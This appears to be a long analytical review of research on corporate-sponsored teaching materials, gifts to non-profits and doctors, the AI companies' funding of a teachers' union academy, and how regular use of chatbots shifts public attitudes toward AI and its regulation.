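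The "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements may have done more for the sponsor's reputation than for its stated purpose. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, cites research from 2009 in which young people who remembered the campaign had a more favourable view of cigarette companies, and this view became still more favourable after the campaign ended. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since people who like a company may remember its advertisements better.

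### A new politics textbook in China

China's government created a much better test of what teaching materials can do. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new high school politics textbooks, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years. In each province, pupils who started high school after the change used the new books for all three years, while those who had started a year earlier kept the old ones.

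In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces. To estimate the effect of new textbooks, they measured the difference between year groups in a province that changed its books and subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that didn't. For example, if trust in officials rose by 5 points where the books changed and by 1 point where they didn't, the new books would account for 4 points.

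The new textbooks moved students' views of officials, democracy and markets by about 10–20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted, enough to move an average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Students who used them trusted officials more, considered bribery less common, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general didn't change, so the books hadn't just made them more trusting overall.

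Cantoni and colleagues also calculated *persuasion rates*, the share of people who adopt a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%. If 60 students in a class of 100 would otherwise have disagreed with the government on some question, the textbooks would have changed the minds of about five. For comparison, the researchers cite estimates of 3–8% for Fox News's effect on American voters.

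The government did not succeed on every subject. It wanted students to care more about the environment, but their attitudes showed a small, statistically insignificant shift in the opposite direction. Their sense of national and ethnic identity barely changed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not differ significantly.

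The changes in attitudes lasted beyond school. When the researchers surveyed students in 2013, some of those they compared had left school nearly three years earlier, and the effect was not limited to students who had just arrived at university. Nobody knows whether it lasted into their thirties.

Only 18.6% of the students who received the survey completed it. The researchers later persuaded 347 others to fill in a paper version, and the effects had the same direction in eight of 12 groups of questions. Students might also have given politically safe answers, but the survey was private and many were willing to be critical. About 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale.

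The textbooks influenced these students even though they knew the Communist Party had an interest in the content, could find other opinions online, and attended Peking University, which has a reputation for liberal views. This weakens the argument that sponsored lessons are harmless because teachers and pupils can recognise the bias.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

A privately funded course also seems to have changed the decisions of American judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center, an academic centre, ran a two-week introduction to economics for federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money. The centre paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

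*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) compares judges' decisions before and after they took the course. The organisers invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied. For about a decade applicants outnumbered places, so some judges had to wait for a later session, which made it less likely that they attended just as their views were changing. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges on the same court in the same year.

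After the course, the judges' written opinions moved towards the vocabulary of law and economics by about 0.3 standard deviations. This effect was clear for three years but later disappeared. The judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, and this change lasted.

The effect on judges' votes lasted longer than the effect on their vocabulary, possibly because economic language was spreading through the courts anyway, so the vocabulary of judges who had attended stood out less over time. A judge may also remain generally suspicious of regulation after forgetting the terms she was taught.

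The course taught that punishment deters crime, and trial judges were more likely to send people to prison in the two years after attending it. The effect was much weaker for drug crimes, and Milton Friedman, one of the best-known teachers, argued for legalising drugs. This pattern suggests that the judges were responding to the lessons and not just to their hosts' generosity.

Paul Samuelson, a liberal economist, lectured in the course alongside Friedman, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the teaching. But George Priest, who regularly taught there, recalled that the course did not offer much balance and that the liberal economists had to stick to topics unfamiliar to them. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous", he wrote. The sponsors could therefore include speakers with different political views without offering a balanced course.

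Ash and colleagues can't completely rule out that judges signed up for the course because their views were already changing. In some versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies had begun to rise before the judges attended. When the researchers allow each judge to follow a separate trend over time, this earlier rise disappears and the effect of the course remains. However, the result on votes does not hold when they weight every case equally, which lets the courts and years with the most cases dominate.

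### What an optional lesson could do

A company's lesson should usually have a much smaller effect than the Chinese textbooks, because it might take an hour, while pupils used the textbooks for three years. Chinese pupils also had to remember the material for their university entrance exam. But the exam explains at most part of the textbooks' effects, because they were mostly similar among pupils who specialised in science, for whom the politics test mattered much less.

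An optional lesson can have some advantages in persuading pupils. Chinese pupils knew who was trying to persuade them, but the Smashed Project's website doesn't disclose who funds the programme. Pupils may also have no previous opinion on a narrow subject. Most children hear about democracy from many people, but one lesson may be all they ever learn about recycling drink boxes, so an hour could affect their beliefs about recycling them more than their trust in government.

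The judges' course is weaker evidence about schoolchildren because the judges were adults who had chosen to spend two weeks studying with eminent economists. It is more like the training that AI companies offer to teachers. Teachers also attend as professionals, often because they expect to learn something useful, and then make decisions that affect other people. A teacher might write her school's AI policy, for example. But most workshops are far shorter than the judges' course, and a teacher who tries an AI lesson plan will soon find out if the advice was bad, while a judge rarely gets such quick evidence about a ruling on pollution.

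The tobacco advertisements reached teenagers across the country, but those aimed directly at teenagers made little measurable difference. This is a reason not to assume that every message persuades. Short lessons about AI that are easy to ignore may do no better.

### What AI companies teach about AI

OpenAI's and Anthropic's free courses in AI literacy have a more useful purpose than a kit that compares pasta sauces, because people need to know how to use chatbots and when to distrust them. A careful rater would check what, if anything, each course teaches about subjects that might make someone more critical of the company, including errors, jobs, users' data, the power of AI companies, severe risks and whether to use AI at all.

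Anthropic developed its *AI Fluency* course with the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller and released it in 2025. The course has four main headings: delegation, description, discernment and diligence. Delegation includes deciding which work a person should do without AI. Discernment means judging AI's answers critically, and the course explains that chatbots can invent facts. Diligence means choosing AI systems carefully, being open about using them and taking responsibility for the result. Jobs, company power and severe risks are not among the four headings.

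The University of Helsinki's course *Elements of AI* (2018) is a useful comparison, although it is not entirely independent of the industry because the university created it with Reaktor, a Finnish technology company. Most of its six chapters explain how AI works, with lessons on probability, machine learning and neural networks. The last chapter covers biased algorithms, faked images, privacy and changes in work. It also discusses the fear of a Terminator-style takeover, mainly to argue that people shouldn't worry about it.

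| Subject | Anthropic's *AI Fluency* | Helsinki's *Elements of AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Limits of chatbots and how to judge their answers | Uncertainty and biased algorithms |
| Jobs | Not a main heading | A topic in the last chapter |
| Users' data | Part of choosing a system responsibly | A topic in the last chapter |
| Power of AI companies | Not a main heading | Not a main heading |
| Severe risks | Not a main heading | Discussed, mostly to play them down |
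| Whether to use AI | Part of delegation | Not a main heading |

Helsinki's course gives more space to AI's effects on society, while Anthropic's gives more help with deciding whether to use a chatbot for a particular task. This is partly because Helsinki's course dates from 2018, when few people needed advice on whether to let AI write an essay. The sponsor's interests don't explain every gap. Anthropic often warns publicly about severe risks from AI, so it probably didn't leave them out of the main headings of a beginners' course to hide them.

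Topic lists are weak evidence of what a course teaches, as the alcohol programmes show. Drinkaware had a lesson with "risks" in its title, but the version for primary schools left out cancer. For a proper study, researchers would have to read the full AI courses and measure how much time each spends on a subject and what it teaches. They should include courses from several companies, universities and public agencies, and ask raters to judge accuracy and completeness without knowing who wrote them. Consumers Union's study lacked both safeguards.

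The raters should also look for the ways sponsored lessons have misled before. Anthropic's emphasis on diligence, like the phrase "responsible drinking", focuses on what the user should do. Checking a chatbot's answers is good advice, but a student who hands in a quotation the chatbot invented might learn only that she should have been more careful, and never ask what the company could do to make such errors rarer.

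The choice of topics also matters in teacher training. A workshop on building classroom tools with Claude may be what teachers want, but it is unlikely to spend much time on whether a school should buy Claude, Gemini or no AI tool at all.

A course could also make AI seem more inevitable in schools than it is. OpenAI tells governments that AI will change many of the skills workers need. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for Exxon's optimism about oil spills was, because people already use AI in a great many jobs. But a pupil who needs to understand AI by 18 doesn't necessarily need a chatbot at eight, and a lesson that treats the first need as proof of the second leaves out most of the argument.

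### Should the companies write the lessons?

According to Consumer Reports, supporters of sponsored materials argued in the 1990s that businesses had information and resources that schools could not easily get elsewhere. This argument is stronger for AI than for a product like breakfast cereal, because developers replace their models every few months and find failures in testing that a textbook author may not hear about until much later. A company can also update an online course in a day, while a school may keep a textbook for years.

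Companies also have some reason to teach the limits of their products. A teacher who trusts a chatbot's false claim and repeats it to her class may stop using the chatbot, so a lesson on checking answers can help both the teacher and the company. Companies have much less reason to teach subjects such as market power or the case for not buying the product. A company's course would therefore probably cover errors better than these subjects, and the headings of *AI Fluency* roughly fit that pattern.

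Technical knowledge doesn't make a company the best judge of how a school should use its product. A school could take a lesson on how chatbots work from Anthropic and write its own on when pupils may use them. It could also use the company's material as an exercise and ask students what a rival, a union or a parent would have added. Some teachers in 1995 defended even badly biased kits, saying pupils could learn to recognise propaganda from them. The Channel One experiment found that lessons can make pupils warier of advertisers, but such lessons depend on teachers, and Consumers Union doubted that most had the training. Its own raters had needed help from specialists.

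Consumers Union recommended that schools put sponsored materials through the same review as other teaching materials. This is harder with AI courses for teachers, because teachers can take them at home without the school reviewing them first. A district could still review the few courses its staff use most and publish a page on what each one leaves out.

Researchers could test the effects fairly cheaply by randomly offering teachers a place on a company's course, a university's course or a waiting list, then questioning all three groups a year later. A quiz on AI terms would not be enough, because the judges kept voting differently after their economic vocabulary had stopped standing out. Researchers would learn more by giving the teachers a realistic proposal to buy a chatbot for their school and seeing what they recommend, what risks they mention and whether they ask for a competing bid.

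## Corporate gifts and the willingness of recipients to criticise

Companies that pay for lessons and training often also give money to organisations that could criticise them, such as charities, universities and unions. This money may make those organisations less willing to criticise the companies.

### Why a recipient might hold back

Suppose a chatbot company gives a parents' association $50,000 for a computer club. A year later the company weakens its privacy terms, and the association says nothing. Its leaders may feel that criticising a generous donor would be ungrateful, or they may hope for another donation. Or the company may have picked this association because its leaders already liked chatbots, in which case they would have kept quiet even without the money.

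Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking at how critical the association was before the gift, what happens once no more money can come, and what happens when a lottery decides who gets it:

| Explanation | Before a gift was in prospect | After the last possible grant | If a lottery picks the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt obligation | As critical as similar groups | Criticism returns slowly, if at all | Winners criticise less than losers |
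| Fear of losing the next grant | As critical as similar groups | Criticism returns quickly | Winners and losers both hold back if they can apply again |
| Choice of friendly recipients | Already less critical | No change | No difference |

Groups that have never received a gift can still be afraid to criticise the donor. If 20 associations hope to get the next grant, comparing the current recipient with the other 19 would understate the effect of grants on criticism, because all 20 have a reason to be careful.

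Choosing friendly recipients can also change a public debate without changing anyone's mind. A friendly association that receives an extra $50,000 can pay someone to write to legislators, while a more critical one without the gift cannot.

### Giving that follows committee seats

Many large American companies give through charitable foundations, which must list their grants in public tax returns. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) used the returns of foundations linked to Fortune 500 and S&P 500 companies to test whether a company gives more to charities in a politician's district when that politician becomes more important to the company.

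The researchers measured a politician's importance to a company by counting how many of the issues it lobbied on were handled by the politician's congressional committees. A member who joins the committee on financial services, for example, becomes more important to a bank. The researchers followed the same company and district over time, so a company's long-standing preference for a district could not explain the results.

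Charitable giving and donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which fund election campaigns, both rose with the number of shared issues. When a member left Congress, giving to charities in their district fell and then recovered. Foundations were more than four times as likely to fund a non-profit if a politician sat on its board, after the researchers accounted for its state, size and field.

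Bertrand and colleagues used the two responses to estimate how much corporate giving is political:

political share of giving = response of charitable giving ÷ response of PAC donations = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

A 10% increase in shared issues went with about 6.4% more PAC money but only 0.4% more charitable giving. If all PAC money is political, and political charity responds just as strongly to shared issues, then about one-sixteenth of charitable giving is political. Companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates in a year.

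The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal responses. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, most corporate giving would have other motives. The study also can't show whether the charities said anything different after receiving the money.

### Writing to the same regulators

US federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules and consider public comments. Both companies and non-profits comment, and regulators may trust non-profits more because they have no obvious financial interest. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared foundations' grants with comments that 892 large companies and about 11,000 non-profits submitted between 2003 and 2016.

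In an average year, about 175 of every 100,000 possible pairs of a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule. A donation from the company to the non-profit in that year or the year before raised the rate by 76%, to about 308 in 100,000. This estimate comes from comparing each pair with itself in other years, so it does not simply reflect drug companies funding health charities. After also allowing for years in which an organisation was unusually active, the increase was 46%. Donations made in the year after a comment showed no such link, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding non-profits for past support.

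The wording of a non-profit's and a company's comments was also more alike than usual for that pair after a recent donation, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This is a small change, and chance alone would produce one as large nearly one time in ten. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that recipients were using the donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, but the tone of the recipients' comments didn't move closer to the donor's either.

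Regulators seem to have paid more attention to companies whose gift recipients also commented. The regulators' published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to such a company's comment, and agencies that regularly name commenters cited the company more often.

Donors may have picked recipients who already agreed with them. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that tries to make housing and credit affordable for poor families. The next year both argued against strict mortgage requirements. The bank wanted to lend more freely, and Greenlining objected that a 20% down payment would stop a generation of first-time buyers from owning a home. Greenlining might well have said so without the grant, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either organisation of deception.

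Bertrand and colleagues call this explanation "comments facilitation", meaning that the money helps a non-profit say what it already believes. They think it less plausible for the wording results, because the company would have to make its grants just when it and the non-profit happened to agree unusually closely. But large companies employ specialists who follow regulators every day, so they may be able to time grants this well. Bertrand and colleagues also point out that facilitation can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money and takes the comment as independent support.

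Silence is harder to study because a non-profit that chooses it leaves no comment to compare. Donations were associated with more commenting, whereas they should have reduced it if companies were mainly buying silence. But a non-profit could still comment when it agrees with a donor and keep quiet when it doesn't, in which case the study would count its comments and could easily miss its silence.

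### When donors stop paying

Individual cases are better evidence of fear. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the coal company Peabody stopped funding the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the federal environmental regulator. When the branch's president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Philip Morris's funding for the Young Women's Christian Association also ended after the association signed a public letter against tobacco marketing.

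A church in Cleveland is a clearer exception to the pattern of companies choosing friendly recipients. Its leader had expressed concerns about an electricity company's plan, and members of the congregation had marched against the plan. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and that year the leader was the main signatory of a letter supporting the plan. He may have felt grateful, hoped for more money or heard a good argument. The church received another donation in 2017.

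Journalists and campaigners uncovered many of these cases because something looked wrong, so the cases don't measure how often gifts have this effect. Some recipients also resisted. The NAACP's national office published a guide in 2019 that warned its branches about energy companies' donations.

### Free samples and trainee doctors

Nobody has randomly assigned corporate grants to charities and counted the charities' criticisms. A related experiment in medicine tested whether free samples affect which drugs doctors choose. *Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?* (Adair and Holmgren, 2005) followed 29 trainee doctors for six months at an inner-city clinic that had free samples of heavily advertised drugs. A randomly chosen half of the trainees agreed not to use the samples.

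The trainees made 390 decisions to start a patient on a drug. Those who could use samples chose an unadvertised drug 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the others. They chose a drug that patients could buy without a prescription 25% of the time, compared with 39%. Each trainee made about 13 of these decisions, so the habits of a few trainees could have shifted the results noticeably.

The samples may have influenced doctors' choices without creating any sense of obligation. A doctor with a free packet in the cupboard has a good reason to give it to a poor patient. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that free access changes people's choices than that it makes them loyal to the giver.

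The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* includes a study by King and colleagues (2013) of 8,602 doctors, some of whom had attended medical schools that restricted gifts from drug and device companies. Doctors who had trained under these restrictions were less likely to prescribe two new psychiatric drugs instead of older alternatives. There was no clear difference for a third new drug, the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

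This suggests that limiting early exposure can have effects that last after graduation, when drug companies can approach the doctors freely. But schools that restrict gifts may also teach more scepticism of marketing, which could account for some of the difference. The schools still taught students about new drugs, and a university could similarly teach students to use AI without letting a company give them accounts.

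Adair and Holmgren's trial gives more direct evidence about the effect of ending exposure, because the trainees who gave up samples worked in the same clinic as those who kept them. The two groups' choices differed within six months. Neither study shows that a doctor who had relied on samples for 20 years would change after giving them up.

Evidence on gifts to practising doctors is weaker. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* reviewed nine studies of free gifts. Five of them linked gifts to more frequent, poorer or costlier prescribing, and three had mixed results. The reviewers rated four of the nine at high risk of bias. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* found that doctors and other prescribers in Washington, D.C., who took less than $500 in gifts in 2013 prescribed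 drugs costing an average of $114, compared with $85 for those who took none. But companies may have directed their gifts to people who already prescribed expensive drugs.

### Why public criticism is different

A doctor prescribes many times a day, usually in private, and often has several suitable drugs to choose from. A small influence in favour of one can change the decision without the doctor noticing. A union rarely denounces a donor, and does so in public after its leaders have discussed it. Those leaders are much more likely than the doctor to notice a conflict of interest, and the donor is certain to notice the criticism.

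Fear of losing corporate support should therefore matter more for public criticism than for the choice between two pills. Leaders of a union or charity also have members or supporters who can punish them for staying silent. When GLAAD, a gay and lesbian organisation, endorsed a merger involving its donor AT&T, the publicity led its president and six board members to resign.

Medical research suggests that recipients are poor judges of their own independence. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* cites a survey in which 61% of American trainee doctors thought drug promotion didn't affect them, but only 16% thought the same of their colleagues. A union leader who sincerely denies that a grant has influenced her may be right, but her denial is not strong evidence.

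### The teachers' union and its AI academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the best case for testing these ideas on AI, because it is likely to criticise AI companies and also receives their money. In July 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $23 million over five years for free teacher training and a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*). The academy's classes were to start with teachers in the city and then expand nationally.

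OpenAI promised $10 million of this: $8 million in direct funding and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Microsoft and Anthropic account for the other $13 million. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of American teachers, so the companies' pledges come to less than $60 per educator.

For a union with about 1.8 million members, $23 million over five years is roughly $2.60 per member a year. The union could presumably survive without the money, but the academy would find that much harder. Fear of losing the next grant should therefore affect the academy's staff more than the union's leaders.

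The union presents the academy as a way for teachers to keep control. At its launch, AFT president Randi Weingarten said AI held "tremendous promise but huge challenges" and called for commonsense guardrails and for putting "teachers in the driver's seat", according to Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions. On Share My Lesson, the union's site for teaching materials, the article *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* describes the training as teacher-led, and the academy's page, *National Academy for AI Instruction*, calls it "built by teachers".

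Even if teachers write every session, they can still depend on the donors for technical help. OpenAI's engineers are most useful to teachers who want to build with OpenAI's tools. A better test of teachers' control than who writes the sessions would be whether the academy would run one on why a district should refuse ChatGPT.

Critics object to the relationship itself. The essay *An Uncomfortable Union* accuses teachers' unions of getting "cozy with the companies who seek to undo them". The union essentially answers that AI is coming into schools anyway, and that teachers will have more influence if they take part. This is a reasonable argument for offering training, but a union could also pay for it from members' dues or ask the state to fund it.

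### What the union has said since

The union has become more demanding since it took the money. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* reported in August 2026 that Weingarten had "partly reversed course" and called for elementary schools to hold off on using AI with students. In May she gave a speech on teaching in the AI era, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026).

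In September the union's criticism extended to governments and jobs. When it announced its safety and privacy standard with Microsoft, it complained that there were no meaningful federal or state rules for AI in schools (AFT, 2026). Less than two weeks later, in *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), AFT urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. On its page about AI in higher education, *Artificial Intelligence* (AFT, 2026), the union calls the prospect of fully autonomous services "a generational threat to campus labor".

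The launch statement of July 2025 mentioned guardrails but made no comparable demand of governments. The statement is a poor baseline, though, because an organisation is unlikely to make its harshest criticism while announcing a gift. A proper comparison would start before the union and the companies began negotiating.

On October 14, the union's lesson site posted *Big Tech Goes to School* (Share My Lesson), which asks who should decide how AI enters classrooms. It names all three donors, along with Google, as companies racing to get their tools into schools, and invites students to discuss corporate interests and public oversight. Its publication suggests that the donors have not bought the union's silence. However, Scot Wilson wrote the piece for Close Up, a partner organisation, so it is better evidence that the union tolerates criticism on its site than that its leaders will criticise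 donors.

The union has also obtained binding commitments from two of the companies. Education Week (2026) reported that Microsoft had made its 30-page agreement with the academy itself and that talks with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," Weingarten said. Anthropic signed a binding agreement with the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, on November 9 (AFT, 2026).

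The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union made its agreement with a company that funds its academy. The objection is partly unfair, since an agreement that protects pupils' data is useful whoever signs it. But somebody has to enforce it, and if Microsoft broke the terms, the academy might have to act against one of its main sources of money. If the funding does make the union less critical, the change could therefore affect which complaints it pursues, even if its speeches stay as tough as before.

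The public record shows that the union kept criticising AI after taking the money. The gift may still have softened its criticism, since public worry about AI may have grown so much by 2026 that the union would otherwise have been even harsher. Comparing it with another teachers' union might help, but *An Uncomfortable Union* reports that the obvious choice, the National Education Association, also has ties to technology companies.

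Comparing companies might be more useful. Google is a major supplier to schools but was not one of the academy's founding donors. Researchers could collect the union's statements from 2023 onwards and count how often it criticised Google, Microsoft and OpenAI by name. If criticism of Google grew after July 2025 while criticism of the two donors didn't, a general increase in worry about AI could not explain the difference. The researchers would have to allow for what each company had done during that period. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives critics more to say about it.

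The five-year pledge also makes it possible to test whether the union softens its criticism for fear of losing funding. If it criticises the donors less harshly as 2030 approaches, and more harshly again once it knows whether they will renew, it was probably protecting the next grant. A lasting sense of obligation should not follow the renewal date so closely.

### Disclosure and independence

Readers can better judge a recipient's statements if they know who funds the recipient. In the United States, corporate foundations must report each grant above $5,000, but gifts that come directly from a company are much harder to trace. Recipients don't always disclose the funding themselves. Bertrand and colleagues cite several AT&T-funded non-profits that supported the company's proposed merger with T-Mobile in comments to the regulator without mentioning the money.

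Disclosure of a gift works best beside the statement the gift might have affected. Burch, Byon and colleagues (2026) state at the front of *How Districts Can Align AI with Students’ Civil Rights* that the Google Foundation supported the project and that the opinions are their own, so a reader can take the funding into account immediately. A more useful note would also give the amount and explain whether the funder could read or change a draft. The AFT's funding is public knowledge, but an official reading the union's comments on an AI bill may not remember a press release from 2025.

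Disclosing a grant does not make the recipient less afraid of losing it. A donor could reduce that fear by paying the full amount at the start, or by letting an independent committee decide on renewals. Recipients could insist on a written right to criticise the donor, and could refuse money that a company can withdraw at will. In the academy's case, lawyers paid by the union could handle complaints about the safety agreements, so that staff whose salaries depend on the companies would not have to decide whether to pursue them.

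Some institutions ban gifts altogether. The University of California, Davis forbids its medical staff to accept even pens and drug samples from sales representatives, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. Schools would give up more under a similar ban on free AI accounts, because a chatbot account is worth more to a teacher than a pen is to a doctor. Staff also need to know the rules. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies.

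## How regular use changes norms about AI and public criticism of it

A grant can make a union's leaders careful about what they say. Most people who get a free chatbot have no grant to lose, but their opinions could still change because they use the product themselves or because everyone around them does.

### How free accounts can change what seems normal

People notice some of the AI use around them but miss much of it. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues had 680 Americans discuss three topics online in groups of five and gave some groups AI tools. People in groups without AI suspected about 14% of the other participants of using it. In groups with a chat assistant, people suspected 39% of the others, but 94% of participants had used it at least once.

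Students who think most of their classmates use AI may start using it to keep up, even if they dislike it. Local News Matters (2026) reported that one computer science student at CSU disliked the idea of using AI but felt there was no choice ("I HAVE TO!"), for fear of falling behind in the job market.

Most people can do something for a long time without finding it acceptable. In CSU's autumn 2025 survey, 95% of respondents had used an AI tool. Yet the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) reports that 23.8% of students strongly agreed that they would feel embarrassed if someone found out they had used AI for schoolwork.

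An institution's purchase can also look like approval. The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that UC faculty warned the system-wide deal with OpenAI could signal "endorsement" of AI use "in all courses". If a lecturer bans chatbots from her writing course, students may see the ban as her personal quirk now that the university provides one, and after enough arguments with them she may come to agree.

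CSU's experience suggests that such a signal doesn't quickly bring faculty into agreement about AI use. Several months after CSU made ChatGPT available everywhere, 18% of the faculty who answered its survey forbade AI, 22% discouraged it, 28% were neutral, 19% encouraged it and 6% required it (CSU's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026)). Nobody had surveyed the whole system on these questions before the purchase, so the faculty may have been even more opposed in 2024.

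The Cal State Student Association reported that students preferred the free version of ChatGPT to CSU's official version because they feared that someone could monitor what they did on the official one. This may partly explain why so few of them used the accounts CSU had paid for.

Finally, institutions write rules to accommodate existing use. San Diego State University (SDSU), a CSU campus, surveyed its students in 2023 after they complained that professors teaching the same course had opposite rules on AI. Its academic senate then approved guidelines, and in 2025 it required every syllabus to state a policy on AI. Professors can still forbid AI, but SDSU requires first-year students to earn a short certificate in using it, so students can no longer avoid the subject entirely.

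More than 80% of SDSU students said they already used ChatGPT when the university introduced ChatGPT Edu in March 2025, according to SDSU (2025), so the free accounts did not start this process there. Free access could matter more in a school where few people would otherwise have tried a chatbot.

American schools are quickly adopting rules about AI. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, 74% of pupils said their school had such rules, up from 51% a year earlier. Of those pupils, 65% were allowed to use AI for at least some schoolwork, up from 55%. The share of all pupils who knew of a rule allowing AI therefore rose from about 28% to 48%. Only 28% said their school gave them AI tools, so many schools allow pupils to use AI without providing it.

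### Acceptance or irritation

Regular use could make people less critical of AI. A teacher who worried about chatbots in August may stop worrying by December if nothing has gone wrong in her classroom. She also has more to lose from a strict AI law once she relies on a chatbot to plan her lessons.

Regular use could also give a teacher reasons to object to AI. She may find invented quotations in her pupils' essays, or notice that they can no longer start an essay by themselves. NPR interviewed a computer science student at San José State, identified only as H, who began using chatbots for emails and then for coding assignments. She found that she was using AI "more as a crutch" and decided to stop.

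Several measures could help decide between these predictions, but each can mislead:

| Measure | If use makes people accept AI | If use reveals faults | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI's answers | Rises with use | Falls as users catch errors | People who trust AI use it more |
| Support for regulation | Falls | Rises | Almost everyone agrees with vague proposals |
| Complaints per user | Fall | Rise | Total complaints rise when more people use AI |
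| Protest | Mostly non-users take part | Users join in | A small group can organise a protest |
| Knowledge of risks | Changes little | Grows | People also learn about risks from the news |

For example, if 3% of 1,000 users complain, a company gets 30 complaints. If it then gains another 9,000 users and only 1% of all 10,000 complain, it gets 100. A journalist who saw only the number of complaints would think people had become much unhappier.

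Trust in the tool and support for regulating its maker can also rise together. A daily train commuter may like trains and still want strict safety inspections, partly because she rides so often. Similarly, a teacher who finds ChatGPT useful has more reason than a non-user to care what OpenAI does with her data or what it will charge in 2028.

Support for AI laws is high even among people who dislike the current rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimated that 93% of respondents who found current regulation too lenient supported legal requirements specific to AI, as did 73% of those who found it too strict. People who strongly expected AI to make life easier were much less worried about it than people who rejected that idea, but being less worried about AI does not necessarily mean opposing a law.

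### When researchers vary how people use AI

Surveys usually find that users like AI more than non-users do. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) reports that American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 expected better effects from it than non-users did, even after the analysis accounted for age, education, income and politics. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that heavier users were more opposed to banning a hypothetical kind of AI that has its own experiences. These differences could easily be selection effects, since people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it.

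The experiment by Møller and colleagues avoids this problem because it assigned AI tools to groups at random. Participants rated their agreement with the same statements before and after about half an hour of discussion. Compared with people who had no AI, those with the chat assistant became 0.41 points more comfortable with AI on social media, on a five-point scale, and came to rate AI-generated content as 0.26 points more accurate.

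People with AI became more comfortable with the technology, but their support for regulating it didn't change. The difference from the group without AI was 0.003 points, and the margin of error makes a shift of more than about a quarter of a point in either direction unlikely. People with AI became more comfortable even though they rated the other participants' comments as less informative than the group without AI did.

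The result on accuracy is less secure than the one on comfort. The researchers tested four AI tools on seven statements, which makes 28 comparisons, and chance alone will usually make one or two of those look significant. The statement on regulation, that AI should be regulated "to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use", was also so general that a person could keep endorsing it while coming to oppose every actual bill. Participants spent only half an hour with a chatbot, which is much less exposure than a year with a free account.

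A longer experiment suggests that people come to accept the particular uses of AI they have practised. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,000 people talked to an AI every day for four weeks. The researchers told some to discuss personal issues, told others to avoid them, and let the rest choose. The share who named AI as a preferred partner for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people told to discuss them and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could choose, but hardly changed among those told to avoid them. The groups differed somewhat at the start, so the researchers accounted for each person's initial preference.

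If this finding applies to teachers, a teacher who uses Claude to write worksheets may come to see AI worksheets as normal without changing her mind about AI that grades essays or counsels pupils. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for teachers might then affect norms about lesson planning more than norms about pupils' use of AI. But the experiment measured people's own preferences, and someone can enjoy confiding in a chatbot and still think others shouldn't.

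Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, show that opinions about AI don't all move in one direction. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who considered using AI at work "not cheating" rose from 57% in the first wave to about 70% in the second and third. Participants also became more confident that AI could solve tasks reliably, but more doubtful that it handled data safely. News about AI could partly explain both the growing acceptance and the growing suspicion.

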